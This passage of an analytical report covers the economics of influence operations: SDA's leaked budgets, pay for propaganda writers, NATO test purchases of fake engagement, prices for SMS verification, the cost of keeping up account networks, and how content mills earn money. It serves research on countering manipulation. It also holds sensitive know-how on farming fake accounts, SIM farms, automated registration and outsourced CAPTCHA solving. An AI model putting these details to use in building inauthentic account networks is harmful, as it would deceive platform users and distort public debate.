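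Team Jorge claimed to have won 27 of its 33 presidential campaigns, according to EUvsDisinfo. Even if that is true, the firm may not have changed any votes, since a firm that works mostly for favourites would win most of its elections anyway. A buyer who can't learn who the other clients were can't tell whether the firm helped them win or they were already likely to.

### The Social Design Agency

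The Social Design Agency (SDA) is the Russian firm behind Doppelgänger, the campaign that cloned Western news sites. An FBI agent states in the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024) that SDA and two other Russian organisations worked under the direction and control of Russia's Presidential Administration. SDA's head, Ilya Gambashidze, used to manage regional election campaigns. Companies at least partly owned by him or a close relative won about $2.7 million in Russian government contracts between 2013 and 2020, according to Voice of America (2024).

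Thousands of SDA's files leaked in 2024. *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024) describes internal records that list "ideologists", eight commentators and a bot farm operator. The firm had more staff than these. Britain later sanctioned 49 of them, including writers, translators and video makers. SDA supplied comments, memes, cartoons, videos and forged documents, often to a quota. One project for Germany and France called for 60 cartoons, 180 memes and 400 comments on articles.

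Advertising is the cost that outsiders have been able to estimate best. In *Influence by Design*, Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova (2025) took prices and click rates from 480 leaked screenshots of SDA's Facebook advertising accounts and applied them to a collection of more than 8,000 Doppelgänger advertisements. This produced the figure of at least $338,000 for Meta's earnings. That money bought about 123,000 clicks, at about $2.75 each. The study covers roughly fifteen months in France, Germany, Poland and Italy, which have about 250 million people, so SDA got about one click for every 2,000 residents.

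Bouchaud and colleagues also compared 452 cartoons from the leak with the pictures in the advertisements. They found 76 of the cartoons in 360 advertisements, and about two thirds of those had appeared within a week of being drawn. These matches are good evidence that the files describe work SDA really did, but they can't show whether the cartoons persuaded anyone.

### What the workers earn

In *The Return of the “Doppelganger”*, a former student at MGIMO, the Moscow university that trains diplomats, told Ulyanova what work on Doppelgänger's websites paid. He joined in 2023 through a related organisation called Dialogue. Translators earned 80,000 roubles a month ($890 at about 90 roubles to the dollar) and writers 100,000 to 120,000 ($1,110 to $1,330), in cash and untaxed, for part-time work from home. Arranging an interview with a sympathetic "expert" earned a bonus of 15,000 to 20,000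 roubles.

The cost per article is harder to work out because the student's account is inconsistent. He describes producing three to five articles a day, but also a quota of 14 or 15 a month and about 150 articles in all. An article would have cost roughly $8 to $21 at the daily rate, or $60 to $90 at the monthly quota. The student is also a single anonymous witness, though some of his instructions matched documents from the SDA leak.

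He says most of his colleagues did not believe what they wrote and stayed for the money. He left once he could afford his rent. A better job elsewhere would have led people like him to quit, just as a pay cut would have.

Pay is far lower in some other countries. In the Central African Republic, the journalist Ephrem Yalike received $50 for each article he wrote for a Russian network, and three articles earned him more than his usual monthly salary. Peruchon and Layan (2026) report in *Propaganda Machine* that he fled the country after his employers suspected him of being a mole and threatened his life. According to leaked documents cited by Bradshaw and colleagues, the Venezuelan government rewarded its trolls with coupons for food and goods, and organised them in military-style units in which each person could run 23 accounts.

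A language model can produce text for less than any of these rates, but Yalike also supplied the name of a real local journalist, which a model can't provide.

### A network's accounts

Yalike's employer, known internally as the Company, is a state network rather than a commercial firm. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who owned the Wagner mercenary group, built it, and Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service took it over after he died in 2023. Its financial accounts are still useful because they show prices that commercial firms do not disclose. An anonymous source sent 76 of its documents to the African newspaper *The Continent*, and a group of news organisations checked them against earlier investigations and with European security sources.

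The Company's budget from January to October 2024 was about 7.3 million (Peruchon and Layan give the figure in both euros and dollars), or about $730,000 a month. By May it had 98 operatives, including analysts in Saint Petersburg and political consultants who travelled through Africa and Latin America. The network planned campaigns against opposition parties and Western companies, then paid local media to carry them.

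Placing articles often cost more than $300,000 a month. The Company paid up to $600 for a placement in Benin, $2,500 in Argentina and $10,000 for an article on Libya. If these payments came out of the main budget, placement took at least 40 per cent of it in those months. The Libya price was 200 times what Yalike got for writing an article. The Company was apparently paying far more for the outlet's audience and reputation than for the writing.

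Placement can also be the main expense in a commercial campaign. Bradshaw and colleagues describe a Canadian firm that worked for political consultants in Ecuador and spent about $1.38 million on Facebook advertisements there and elsewhere in Latin America.

### Where the money goes

The documents rarely separate the four main costs of a campaign, but together they give at least one price for three of them.

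| Operation | Content | Accounts | Placement | Management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aglaya | One fee of €2,500 a day covers everything | Same fee | Same fee | Same fee |
| Doppelgänger | $890 to $1,330 a month per translator or writer | No figure | At least $338,000 for Meta advertisements in four countries | No figure |
| The Company | $50 per article in the Central African Republic | No figure | Often over $300,000 a month | Up to $430,000 a month, including all other costs |
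| Canadian firm in Ecuador | No figure | No figure | $1.38 million for Facebook advertisements | No figure |

None of these sources lists a price for accounts. Accounts may be too cheap to have their own budget line, or the operators may include the cost in another line.

A rough comparison with placement costs suggests that writing was a large expense for Doppelgänger. The former student said that the German and French website networks had 8 to 12 writers each. At the rates he gave, 16 to 24 people would cost between $14,000 and $32,000 a month, while the Meta advertisements cost at least $22,500 a month on average. Cheap text could therefore save the campaign a substantial amount. The Company would save a smaller share of its spending because so much of it went to placement.

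Profit margins are the hardest to establish, because no leaked document shows both a commercial firm's fee and its full costs. If Aglaya had put ten people on a twelve-week campaign at the top Moscow rate, their wages would have come to about €34,000, a sixth of the €210,000 fee. Some of the rest would go on accounts and placement, but a firm with such costs could lose a good deal of income before the work became unprofitable. Replacing all ten people with a model would add at most a sixth of the fee to the firm's profit.

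Leaked budgets for pro-Russian influence work in Moldova suggest that managers take much of the money. According to Veridica's *The Shadow Factory of Influence*, an opinion piece, top managers earned 250,000 to 400,000 roubles a month and ordinary employees 30,000 to 70,000. Up to 30 or 40 per cent of the budget fell under headings such as "special projects" and "other expenses", which Veridica believes hide embezzlement through fictitious contracts and inflated invoices. The vague headings do not prove theft, since a covert operation has other reasons to be vague. But if Veridica is right, a funding cut might reduce the managers' share first and leave the output much the same.

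Some contractors make their profit in a different business. Prigozhin owned the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll factory", which was part of an operation that employed hundreds of people on an annual budget of millions of dollars, according to a complaint from the US Department of Justice. Shekhovtsov argues that Prigozhin offered the agency's services to the Kremlin in return for rewards to his other companies, which won state catering contracts worth hundreds of billions of roubles. If Shekhovtsov is right, the agency could lose money every year and still be a good investment, so measures aimed at its own income would not have made it unprofitable for Prigozhin.

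### Clients can't measure results

Most of what SDA reported to the Presidential Administration was much harder for a client to check than clicks on an advertisement. The firm claimed that its bots, which it called the "Russian Digital Army", produced 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024. If the eight commentators had written them by hand, each would have had to post about 35,000 a day, or one every two and a half seconds around the clock. Either software posted nearly all of them or the number is false, and in both cases the figure is little evidence of how many people read them.

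Thomas and Reyes suggest that clients may eventually stop accepting such totals and ask for evidence from opinion polls. SDA's documents show why that might not help. Laine and Morozova found that one project would count as a success if the far-right party Alternative for Germany reached 20 per cent in the polls. Another target was for 55 per cent of Germans to be unwilling to sacrifice their well-being for victory. But German voters also respond to energy prices, migration and their own government, so a contractor can claim credit for a rise that would have happened anyway. After right-wing parties gained seats in the 2024 European elections, SDA internally described its social media campaign as a serious success.

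To find out, SDA would have needed places where it did nothing. One plan for Ukraine divided the country into 20 regions with separate operations for each, so SDA could have made a fair comparison by leaving out five at random. Instead, the plan called for 50,000 comments a month across all 20.

The officials who commission the work have little reason to insist on a better test, because they too have superiors to impress. Sofia Zakharova, the Kremlin official who worked most closely with SDA, celebrated when Americans repeated an invented story about child abductions. A second leak, described in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026), includes a report on an operation that left severed pigs' heads outside mosques in and around Paris. The report ends with a long list of news articles about the attack. Another internal report claims 86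 million views for a false story about a luxury flat in Dubai. Peruchon and Layan note that the Company's staff did much the same, taking credit for other organisations' achievements and glossing over their own failures.

Contractors can measure their success by press coverage, which their opponents help produce, so an alarmed report about a weak campaign can help a contractor renew its contract. Bouchaud and colleagues found that SDA tracked news reports and research about Doppelgänger to judge how well the campaign was doing. Pamment and Tsurtsumia, in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, studied more than 3,000 of the leaked files and concluded that some Western analyses had overestimated the campaign's impact. On the Lawfare podcast, Thomas Rid, a professor of strategic studies who also wrote about the files, described a feedback loop in which fear of influence operations helps make them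 a significant threat.

A contractor with a quota of comments can therefore use AI to fill it for almost nothing, and keep the difference for as long as the client keeps paying the old price. Once clients learn that comments are nearly free to produce, they will presumably pay less for them or ask for something harder to fake, such as coverage in a real newspaper.

### What exposure ended

Exposure has not put SDA out of business. Meta linked the firm to Doppelgänger in December 2022, and Western sanctions and the first leak followed. In September 2024 the US Department of Justice moved to seize 32 of the campaign's web domains. Ulyanova found that several sites kept their names but moved to new addresses, and that at least six were still publishing. The second leak shows SDA working throughout 2025 and planning for 2026. One plan, translated by Khodorkovsky in *Projects 2026*, sets a target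 of 50 publications a month for each of four websites that pose as a think tank. Nobody has verified that SDA met its targets.

Exposure did cause the firm some trouble. After the first leak, Zakharova demanded to know why anyone had taken notes at closed meetings. Staff physically disconnected the webcams and microphones on office laptops, and someone began reporting Gambashidze's movements to her. These were small burdens for a contractor whose only important customer already knew what it was buying. Pamment and Tsurtsumia go further and conclude that SDA exploited the countermeasures to strengthen its position.

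Other firms and managers carried on the work of Prigozhin's businesses. The Internet Research Agency had faded by the time he was killed in 2023, and Shekhovtsov attributes SDA's rise to Gambashidze's success in filling the vacuum. The Company came under new management but kept many of Prigozhin's former associates in senior posts. A year after his death, it spent 12,347 roubles on 245 carnations, apparently in his memory, according to its expense reports.

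EUvsDisinfo argues that states hire private firms partly so they can deny involvement. SDA kept its contract after several governments publicly named it, which suggests that deniability was not the main thing the Kremlin was buying. The Presidential Administration seems to value SDA's output, or at least the reports of it, enough to do without secrecy.

A firm that sells to many politicians may be easier to damage, because a candidate caught using a notorious contractor could lose the election. Such a firm can change its name, but then it can't cite the past victories its sales pitch depends on. We can't tell from the public evidence how often this happens. SDA's meetings became public because people wrote them down and someone obtained the files. A firm that takes cash, keeps no minutes and never pitches to a journalist will not appear in any of these records.

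## Test purchases and price tracking of fake accounts and engagement

The leaked files of propaganda contractors don't list a separate price for accounts, but suppliers of fake accounts and engagement advertise their prices and sell to almost anyone. Researchers can therefore place an order, check what arrives and count how much of it a platform later removes.

### How the sellers work

NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, studied the market for fake accounts and engagement in 2018 and found that it operated surprisingly openly. Specialist suppliers already sold the trade control software, ready-made accounts, mobile internet connections and SMS verification codes.

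*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk, 2024) describes how sellers build a stock of fake accounts in two stages. They first register accounts in bulk, using temporary phone numbers or a SIM farm, which is a bank of many SIM cards. They then "farm" the accounts by adding friends, liking posts and joining groups, because platforms often flag a new account that suddenly becomes very active. Special browsers make one computer look like many devices. Ukrainian authorities have dismantled more than 80 such farms, with around 10 million fake accounts between them, since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

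Other suppliers pay people to open accounts. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes a client who paid online workers about $252 to open 2,290 YouTube accounts, or 11 cents each. The client refused to pay for any account that YouTube asked to verify by phone. Software that looks for many accounts made by one person would probably miss these, since a different person opened each one.

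Customers often buy through a "panel", a website that sells likes, followers and views for many platforms. *DarkGram* (2024) found 4,051 of these sites in Telegram channels, covering 51 platforms. Sellers post pictures of past deliveries as proof and offer free trials. Some also promise to replace anything that disappears, which would make the seller pay when a platform removes fake engagement, but the promise may be worth little. *Followers or Phantoms?* (2014) describes an order of 1,000 Twitter followers with a one-year guarantee. Within days fewer than 800 were left, and no replacements arrived.

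Accounts with a history and an audience are priced much higher than blank ones. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) collected 38,000 listings and found median asking prices of $298 on Instagram and $755 on TikTok, while a blank Instagram account costs less than one euro cent.

### What the NATO centre bought in 2025

The centre has run test purchases since 2019. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) covers the sixth round, from September to November 2025. The team opened 28 accounts on seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts and ordered engagement for them from ten sellers. It identified 30,011 accounts that delivered the engagement. The team tracked the engagement for four weeks and checked after five weeks which accounts still existed.

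The posts received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, a total of 99,045. The study's figure of "over 100,000" may include followers, which it does not list separately.

The study gives €252 as the cost of this engagement and also as the cost of a separate test with advertisements. The figure is probably for the advertising test, whose two parts cost €130 and €121. The ten cryptocurrency payments to sellers are a better guide to the cost of the ordinary engagement. They came to about $230, or roughly €200, which is about a fifth of a cent per item.

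The next table compares prices with removals. A basket contains 100 likes, 100 comments, 1,000 views and 100 followers. The basket prices come from PPC Land, a trade news site that covers online advertising.

| Platform | One account (euro cents) | Basket (€) | Accounts removed after five weeks | Engagement left after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.3 | 12.08 | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 12.05 | 55% | 56% |
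| VKontakte | 71.5 | 3.52 | 96% | 70% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 2.73 | 39% | 79% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 2.36 | 4% | 83% |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 1.73 | 22% | 84% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 1.41 | 55% | 100% |

The study gives TikTok's remaining engagement as 83.13 per cent in its text and 68.13 per cent in a table. The figure in the text is more likely to be right, because the text ranks TikTok among the weakest platforms, next to Instagram, and 68.13 per cent would have put it third. Either figure is an improvement on 99.85 per cent in 2024.

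Platforms removed an average of 50.4 per cent of accounts, counting each platform equally. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues compare this with 13 per cent in 2024, but the 2024 study gave 15 per cent. The 13 per cent figure seems to come from dividing six platforms' results by seven. The Russian network VKontakte also raises the new average, because it went from removing 2 per cent of accounts to 96 per cent. For the other five platforms tested in both rounds, the average rose from 18 to 40 per cent.

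Some of that rise may come from changes in the experiment. The team waited five weeks instead of four before checking the accounts and bought about four times as much engagement. Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk thought the 2024 purchases had probably escaped notice because they were so small.

Deleting a fake account does not always delete the engagement it produced. VKontakte removed nearly all the accounts but left 70 per cent of the engagement, and Bluesky left all of it. The seller then has to replace the accounts, but the customer keeps the remaining engagement. User reports had little effect on any platform. No platform removed more than a quarter of the accounts the team reported, and X removed only 2.5 per cent, although it had found most of the fake accounts by itself.

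The team also wrote a program that opened accounts automatically, using bought phone and email verifications. TikTok and YouTube didn't require it to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from software. Instagram and X usually did, but an outside service could solve the puzzles. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the new accounts immediately. Another program generated text, images and video with AI and published them on every platform without human help after the initial set-up. Ten euros paid for hundreds of videos or thousands of images.

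Accounts that can run advertisements cost more. PPC Land reports prices of €12.93 for one on YouTube and €1.44 for one on Facebook. The team spent €130 on advertisements and got 206,234 views, or about 63 cents per thousand. Fake views on X cost about a tenth as much, but the advertising views presumably came mostly from real people, whom the platform had selected. The team then paid €121 for fake comments under the advertisements. Instagram let through more than three times the number ordered, and TikTok let through none. The study reports 17,442 of these comments, which is so close to the 17,553 in the main order that one of the totals may be a mistake.

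### Prices and removals since 2019

In 2019, NATO StratCom COE bought about 54,000 interactions for €300, or €5.50 per thousand. It paid about €2.40 per thousand in 2024 and about €2 in 2025. The comparison is rough because the mix of likes, comments and views changed each time, but it shows no sign that engagement as a whole has become more expensive.

Platforms have become better at removing purchased engagement, but only recently. Four weeks after the 2019 purchases, about 80 per cent of the engagement was still online on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. The average for the same four platforms was 93 per cent in 2022, 83 per cent in 2024 and 66 per cent in 2025.

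Removal seems to affect prices. In 2025, the seven platforms ranked in the same order by basket price as by the share of engagement they removed. X and YouTube removed the most, and a basket there cost more than three times as much as anywhere else. Removal probably raises prices because sellers have to make more attempts for each item that survives. In the 2024 round, for example, they delivered only half of the comments ordered on X.

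A comparison of seven platforms at one point in time can't establish that removal causes high prices, and the changes over time fit that explanation less well. Between 2024 and 2025, basket prices fell on Facebook, TikTok and VKontakte, although all three removed more engagement than before. Cheaper production or more competition among sellers could have outweighed the sellers' extra losses from removal. Even on X, the whole basket costs only €12, which would not deter a political client.

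### The price of a verification code

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks the price of SMS verification. Vendors receive the code on a phone number they control and pass it to the customer, who can then open an account without owning a phone. University of Cambridge researchers launched the index's public website in December 2025, when they published a year of its data in *Science*.

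According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the researchers found 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and chose those in the top ten with open data on prices and stock. A script collects each vendor's price and stock for every combination of country and platform. The index averages these prices, giving more weight to offers with more stock. It covered 546 platforms at its first release. The methodology page mentions five vendors in the index, but the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* says it uses four at a time.

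From July 2024 to July 2025, the average price of a verification was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. The worldwide average by platform was $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

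Strict SIM rules in one country do little to protect its Facebook users. An operator can register an account with a Russian number and post about an American election, and few readers will notice, so the relevant price is the one in the cheapest usable country. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an operator who wants to pass as a local needs a local number.

A cheap verification code doesn't always produce a working account. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, it succeeded 21 per cent of the time with one large vendor and more than 90 per cent with another. Much of the difference comes from whether the vendor uses physical SIM cards or virtual numbers, which are cheaper but easier for platforms to recognise. If both vendors charged 26 cents per attempt and gave no refunds, a working account would cost an average of $1.24 from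 the first and less than 29 cents from the second.

The team also looked at prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12 per cent on Telegram and 15 per cent on WhatsApp, but the team found no link with elections on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. This fits the idea that influence operations need local numbers for the messaging apps, but the price data don't identify the buyers, who could include scammers or ordinary campaign firms. The increase is also small. At the average price, it would add about $150 to the cost of 1,000 WhatsApp accounts.

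In December 2025, the index's website listed a US number for WhatsApp at about $3 and one for X at 8 cents, according to The Jerusalem Post. SMS-Activate, one of the four vendors behind the published data, closed on 29 December 2025, according to Davis's *SMS Activate Alternatives*, a blog post that recommends rival services. Later changes in the index could partly reflect the change of vendors.

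The Cambridge index and the NATO centre's experiments are not fully independent. Anton Dek, who co-led the *Science* study, also co-wrote an earlier study of what ten euros of manipulation buys, and the company Trementum worked on both the index and the 2025 purchases. The index records asking prices, whereas the centre paid for engagement and counted what it received.

### What a high price means

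Fake account prices can rise because sellers' costs increase or because demand grows. Strong defences raise sellers' costs, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues treat high prices partly as a sign that a platform is trying to stop fake accounts. This interpretation fits VKontakte, which allows registration only through its mobile app and had by far the most expensive accounts in 2025.

WhatsApp prices are harder to interpret. Jon Roozenbeek, the other co-leader of the *Science* study, told The Jerusalem Post that the high prices might reflect stricter vetting. His team attributes the price rise before elections to demand. Both explanations can be right, because vetting could keep the price high all year while demand raises it further for a month.

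Sales figures would help to distinguish stronger defences from stronger demand, since stronger defences should reduce the number of accounts sold and stronger demand should increase it. The index records stock instead of sales, and stock can fall either because vendors find it harder to obtain numbers or because customers are buying them faster.

Low prices can also be misleading, because accounts may be cheap even when the platform removes most of them. X accounts cost only 1.3 cents each, yet X removed 82 per cent of them within five weeks. They are cheap because they are easy to open and because buyers will not pay much for an account that will probably be gone in a month.

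### Keeping 1,000 accounts alive

The cost of maintaining a network depends on how often a platform removes accounts as well as on what each one costs. Suppose that an operator wants 1,000 working accounts at all times, and that the platform removes accounts at a steady rate, so that a share r of any batch has gone after five weeks. The operator then needs

replacements per five weeks = 1,000 × −ln(1 − r)

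where ln is the natural logarithm. If r is 50 per cent, this gives 693 replacements. The number is higher than 500 because some of the replacements disappear too.

The table shows the replacements needed over a year and their cost at two prices. Eight cents is close to the price of a blank Facebook account, and €5 is an invented price for an account farmed for several weeks.

| Removed within five weeks | Replacements per year | Cost at €0.08 each | Cost at €5 each |
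|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (TikTok, 2025) | 420 | €34 | €2,100 |
| 15% (average, 2024) | 1,700 | €135 | €8,500 |
| 50% (average, 2025) | 7,200 | €580 | €36,000 |
| 82% (X, 2025) | 17,800 | €1,430 | €89,000 |
| 96% (VKontakte, 2025) | 33,500 | €2,680 | €167,000 |

Raising the removal rate from 15 to 50 per cent more than quadruples the number of replacements. That adds less than €450 a year for an operator who uses blank accounts, but nearly €28,000 for one who needs farmed accounts. At each platform's own price and removal rate, maintaining 1,000 accounts for a year would cost about €21 on Instagram, €230 on X and €24,000 on VKontakte.

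These prices also change the earlier estimate of the cost of a post, which assumed a $2 account that lasted for 20 posts. A ten-cent account with the same lifespan adds half a cent per post instead of ten cents. Doubling its price would raise the total cost of a lightly reviewed AI post by less than 2 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the $2 account. Friction would have to multiply the price many times to affect operators who can work with blank accounts.

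An operator with its own SIM cards may pay less than the market price. *Identity Amortization* (2026) uses older data on Google accounts, in which 58 per cent of abusive accounts belonged to groups of five or more sharing a phone. A single verification code then cost 14 cents, and a SIM card cost 14 to 42 cents. If five accounts share a card, it costs 3 to 8 cents per account. However, sharing makes the accounts riskier to use, because a platform that links all five to the same number can remove them together.

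### Two campaigns against an invented company

Panels sell likes and followers. For its report *The Price of Influence*, the security company Recorded Future tested in 2019 what a more complete service would cost. Its researchers invented a company, then hired one seller on a Russian-language criminal forum to praise it and another to ruin its reputation. The first campaign cost $1,850 and the second $4,200, and the whole process took less than a month.

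The first seller created social media profiles for the company, gathered more than 100 followers for each and placed two flattering articles, one of them in a newspaper almost a century old. The second seller placed articles that accused the company of mistreating its staff. Older accounts posted links to the articles, and newer accounts reposted the links and befriended people in the target country. This seller said it usually created a few thousand accounts for a campaign because platforms would ban many of them.

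Six websites appear on both sellers' price lists for placing articles, and the second seller asked 2.2 to 2.6 times as much as the first for each of them. The second seller may have charged extra for the risk of publishing an attack, or simply have kept a larger profit. The lists also include well-known titles, such as the *Financial Times* at $49,440, but there is no evidence that the sellers could place anything there.

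Individual items cost far more than on a panel. Popken reports in *Trolls for hire* that a social media post cost $8 and ten comments cost $100, while a fake comment in the 2025 advertising test cost less than a cent. The products differ, because a comment that argues a client's case takes more work than a generic one. A language model can now do much of that extra work, which is a reason to expect the price of tailored comments to fall towards the panel price.

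Nobody could measure the effect of the two campaigns. The company did not exist, so no one was discussing it, and platforms may have had less reason to look closely. The experiment shows that the sellers delivered articles and accounts in 2019, but not that a real company would have lost any customers.

### Most buyers are not political

NATO StratCom COE estimated in 2019 that more than 90 per cent of purchased engagement served commercial purposes. Sellers don't disclose their customers, so the centre's researchers look at what else the accounts they hire are doing. In 2024 they followed 6,632 accounts and found them promoting cryptocurrency, personal blogs, online shops and an OnlyFans model. They also found political content on about 17 topics on X, but none on Instagram or YouTube. In 2025 scams and commercial promotions still dominated, though more accounts than before amplified praise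 for China's armed forces.

This method does not show whether a politician bought the fake engagement on their page. Sellers make accounts look real by having them follow pages and like posts, so a fake account may follow a politician only as camouflage. In 2019 the centre found fake engagement on 721 political pages and 52 official government pages, but rivals or supporters could have bought it without the page owners' knowledge.

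Commercial customers probably dominate because there are more of them and they buy all year. A shop or an aspiring influencer can earn money directly from looking popular, while most candidates need the service only around an election. The estimate also misses much state activity. Dek notes in the University of Cambridge announcement that state actors often rely on their own closed infrastructure, although he suspects they outsource some work to smaller sellers.

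Political operators therefore benefit from an industry that other customers largely pay for. If every political client left, most sellers could carry on, and their accounts would still be available at the next election. Because political operators depend on this industry, a platform can also disrupt their campaigns by removing ordinary spam accounts, without having to decide which opinions are genuine. In the 2019 test, as many as four in five of the accounts used for manipulation on Facebook had also engaged with political content.

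## Audits of what political content mills earn from advertising and platform payouts

Fake accounts and engagement are so cheap that a content mill's survival depends mainly on its income. Auditors estimate this income using public view counts, payment links and what operators say about themselves.

### How views turn into money

A Facebook page can earn platform payouts only if Meta admits its owner to the content monetization programme. *Why Meta is paying for controversial content* (Cinque, 2026) explains that Meta launched the programme in 2024, admits creators by invitation and doesn't publish its criteria, though anyone can register interest. Owners who are admitted can earn money from public videos, photos, stories and text posts. Meta counts the views it considers eligible, which it calls "qualified views". In March 2026 it said it would give more weight to long watch times and deeper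 engagement. Owners see an approximate rate per thousand qualified views, but Meta doesn't disclose how it calculates each payment. Facebook paid creators nearly $3 billion in 2025.

Meta decides separately whether a post may stay online, how widely to recommend it and whether to pay for it. Pisoni found in *Meta Has Paid Far Right Accounts for Their Posts* (2026) that the company's invitation-only payment programme included accounts that promoted white supremacy and neo-Nazi rhetoric.

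YouTube pays creators 55 per cent of the net advertising revenue from ordinary videos and 45 per cent from Shorts, its short format. TikTok pays for original videos of at least a minute once they reach 1,000 qualified views. Under rules X announced for 8 September 2026, creators earn money when their posts appear in the home feeds of paying subscribers.

To earn money from advertising, a website needs an advertising network to accept it, but it doesn't need an invitation from a platform. When a reader opens a page, software auctions the advertising space and sends bidders data about the page and the visitor. Advertisers' software bids almost instantly, and the highest bidder's advertisement appears. Several intermediaries may handle the sale, and each takes a share of the money.

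Some sellers pool the advertising space of many sites under one account. A bidder may then see only the account, or the name of a respectable site in the pool, so it can't easily tell that the advertisement will run on a content mill. A mill that one network has rejected can sometimes reach the same advertisers through a pool.

NewsGuard (2024), a company that sells ratings of news sites, summarised a *Nature* study in which Stanford and Carnegie Mellon researchers used its data. They examined nine million advertisements from 42,000 advertisers. In the leading industries, 46 to 80 per cent of brands regularly advertised on misinformation sites without meaning to. Consumers' demand for a brand fell by 13 per cent when its advertisements appeared on such sites, so companies that find out have a commercial reason to stop advertising there.

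Operators can also earn money without advertisers, through donations, subscriptions and book sales, and successful ones can sell courses to people who want to copy the business. They can keep collecting course fees after one page loses its payouts, although students would presumably stop enrolling if payouts ended everywhere.

### How many low-credibility publishers earn advertising money

Science Feedback's *Online misinformation pays. Why?* compares low- and high-credibility publishers in Europe. Science Feedback is a non-profit in which scientists review published claims. The percentages for YouTube and Facebook cover only accounts eligible to earn money.

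| Share earning advertising money | Low credibility | High credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible YouTube channels | 55.6% | 75.0% |
| Websites with Google display advertisements | 48.1% | 79.2% |
| Eligible Facebook pages | 41.7% | 68.3% |

A low-credibility website or Facebook page was about 60 per cent as likely to earn money in this way as a credible one, and a low-credibility YouTube channel was about 74 per cent as likely. Enforcement by the platforms could explain the gaps, but so could differences in who applies, because established publishers have staff who pursue every source of income, while some conspiracy theorists may never apply. The percentages are based on how many publishers earn money, so a channel that earns $5 a month counts as much as one that earns $5,000.

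Advertisers seem to do little to avoid unreliable publishers. Professionals who place advertisements told Science Feedback that advertisers mostly accept the platforms' default settings. On X and YouTube, poor-quality advertisers, such as sellers of dubious health products, appeared about as often beside credible content as beside unreliable content. If careful brands had been avoiding unreliable content, poor-quality advertisers should have made up a larger share of the advertisers there.

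Any such comparison depends on a list of unreliable publishers, and people disagree about who belongs on it. A moderate number of mistakes barely changes the result, though. If one in ten of the YouTube channels on the low-credibility list were really credible and earned money at the same rate as credible channels, the figure for the rest would be 53.4 per cent instead of 55.6. Mistakes matter much more when an advertising network uses such a list to cut off payments.

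### Estimates based on traffic and advertising spending

The Global Disinformation Index tried to estimate income in its 2026 study of Germany. It used keyword searches to find 23 websites, 29 X accounts and 29 Telegram channels that regularly pushed what the organisation calls adversarial narratives. It then looked for payment links, bank details, online shops and advertising files. The study included only channels with signs of at least one source of income, so it can't show how common such income is.

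The category is also broad, covering antisemitism and false claims about vaccines but also complaints that the government suppresses free speech and arguments against supporting Ukraine. Some of these publishers probably argue openly for views they hold, which makes them neither influence operations nor content mills.

The researchers estimated income with one formula:

income = (counted views ÷ 1,000) × revenue per thousand views

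They counted the advertisements shown on websites and assumed that every thousand earned $4 to $9. They estimated how many views on X came from verified users and assumed that every thousand of those earned $0.025 to $0.125. At these rates, earning $1,000 takes 111,000 to 250,000 advertisements on a website, or 8 million to 40 million views from verified users on X. That gives an operator a strong reason to use social media to send readers to a website.

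The study's figure of up to €15,000 a month is its top estimate for a single website. The busiest site had 500,000 views in January 2026, so it would need about four advertisements per page at the highest rate to earn that much. If the $4 to $9 benchmark already covers all the advertisements on a page, as such benchmarks often do, the maximum is nearer $4,500. The researchers think they probably underestimated traffic, though.

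Four of the websites both carried advertisements and sold merchandise. Merchandise made up between 13 and 67 per cent of their estimated income from these two sources, averaging 38 per cent. A typical site would therefore keep more than a third of that income even if every advertising network dropped it. On Telegram, none of the channels used the platform's own payout programme, and commissions on other companies' products were the most common source of income.

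The 29 X accounts earned an estimated few thousand euros a week, apparently in total. Their income peaked during the American operation to capture Venezuela's president, the January protests in Iran and the start of the US war with Iran. If a platform takes two weeks to demonetize an account, it could act after the account's most profitable days have passed.

Another approach is to estimate what advertisers spend. Patel, Ramachandran and Ross (2026), in *Advertising Payments to News Websites That Publish Health Misinformation*, estimated that government and health organisations spent nearly $37 million on 11 news sites over four years, according to CIDRAP's *CDC, health groups spent millions to buy ads on websites*. That averages about $840,000 per site per year from these advertisers alone, though the sites received less if intermediaries took a share.

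Sums this large suggest that the recipients are established publishers with big audiences rather than one-person content mills. Withdrawing the advertisements may also hinder health campaigns, which marketing experts told CIDRAP need to reach vaccine-hesitant people wherever they read.

### What Facebook page owners say they earn

*Hate for profit* (2025), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), describes a network of 89 Facebook pages and 39 groups run from Sri Lanka for British audiences. ISD, which researches extremism and disinformation, started with a few suspicious pages and followed their links to others. The pages followed one another, used near-identical advertisements and made the same mistakes, such as "fallow" for "follow". Together, the pages and groups had 1.6 million followers and members, though one person could follow several. The ten most viewed posts received 45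 million views.

More than 90 per cent of the pages and groups posted about migration, nearly always negatively. But some occasionally shared pro-immigration posts, and one page had belonged to a Mexican church before the page switched to AI-generated anti-migrant content. ISD concluded that the operators wanted money rather than political change. A man who ran an online academy used pages from the network as examples when teaching students how to earn payouts from political content.

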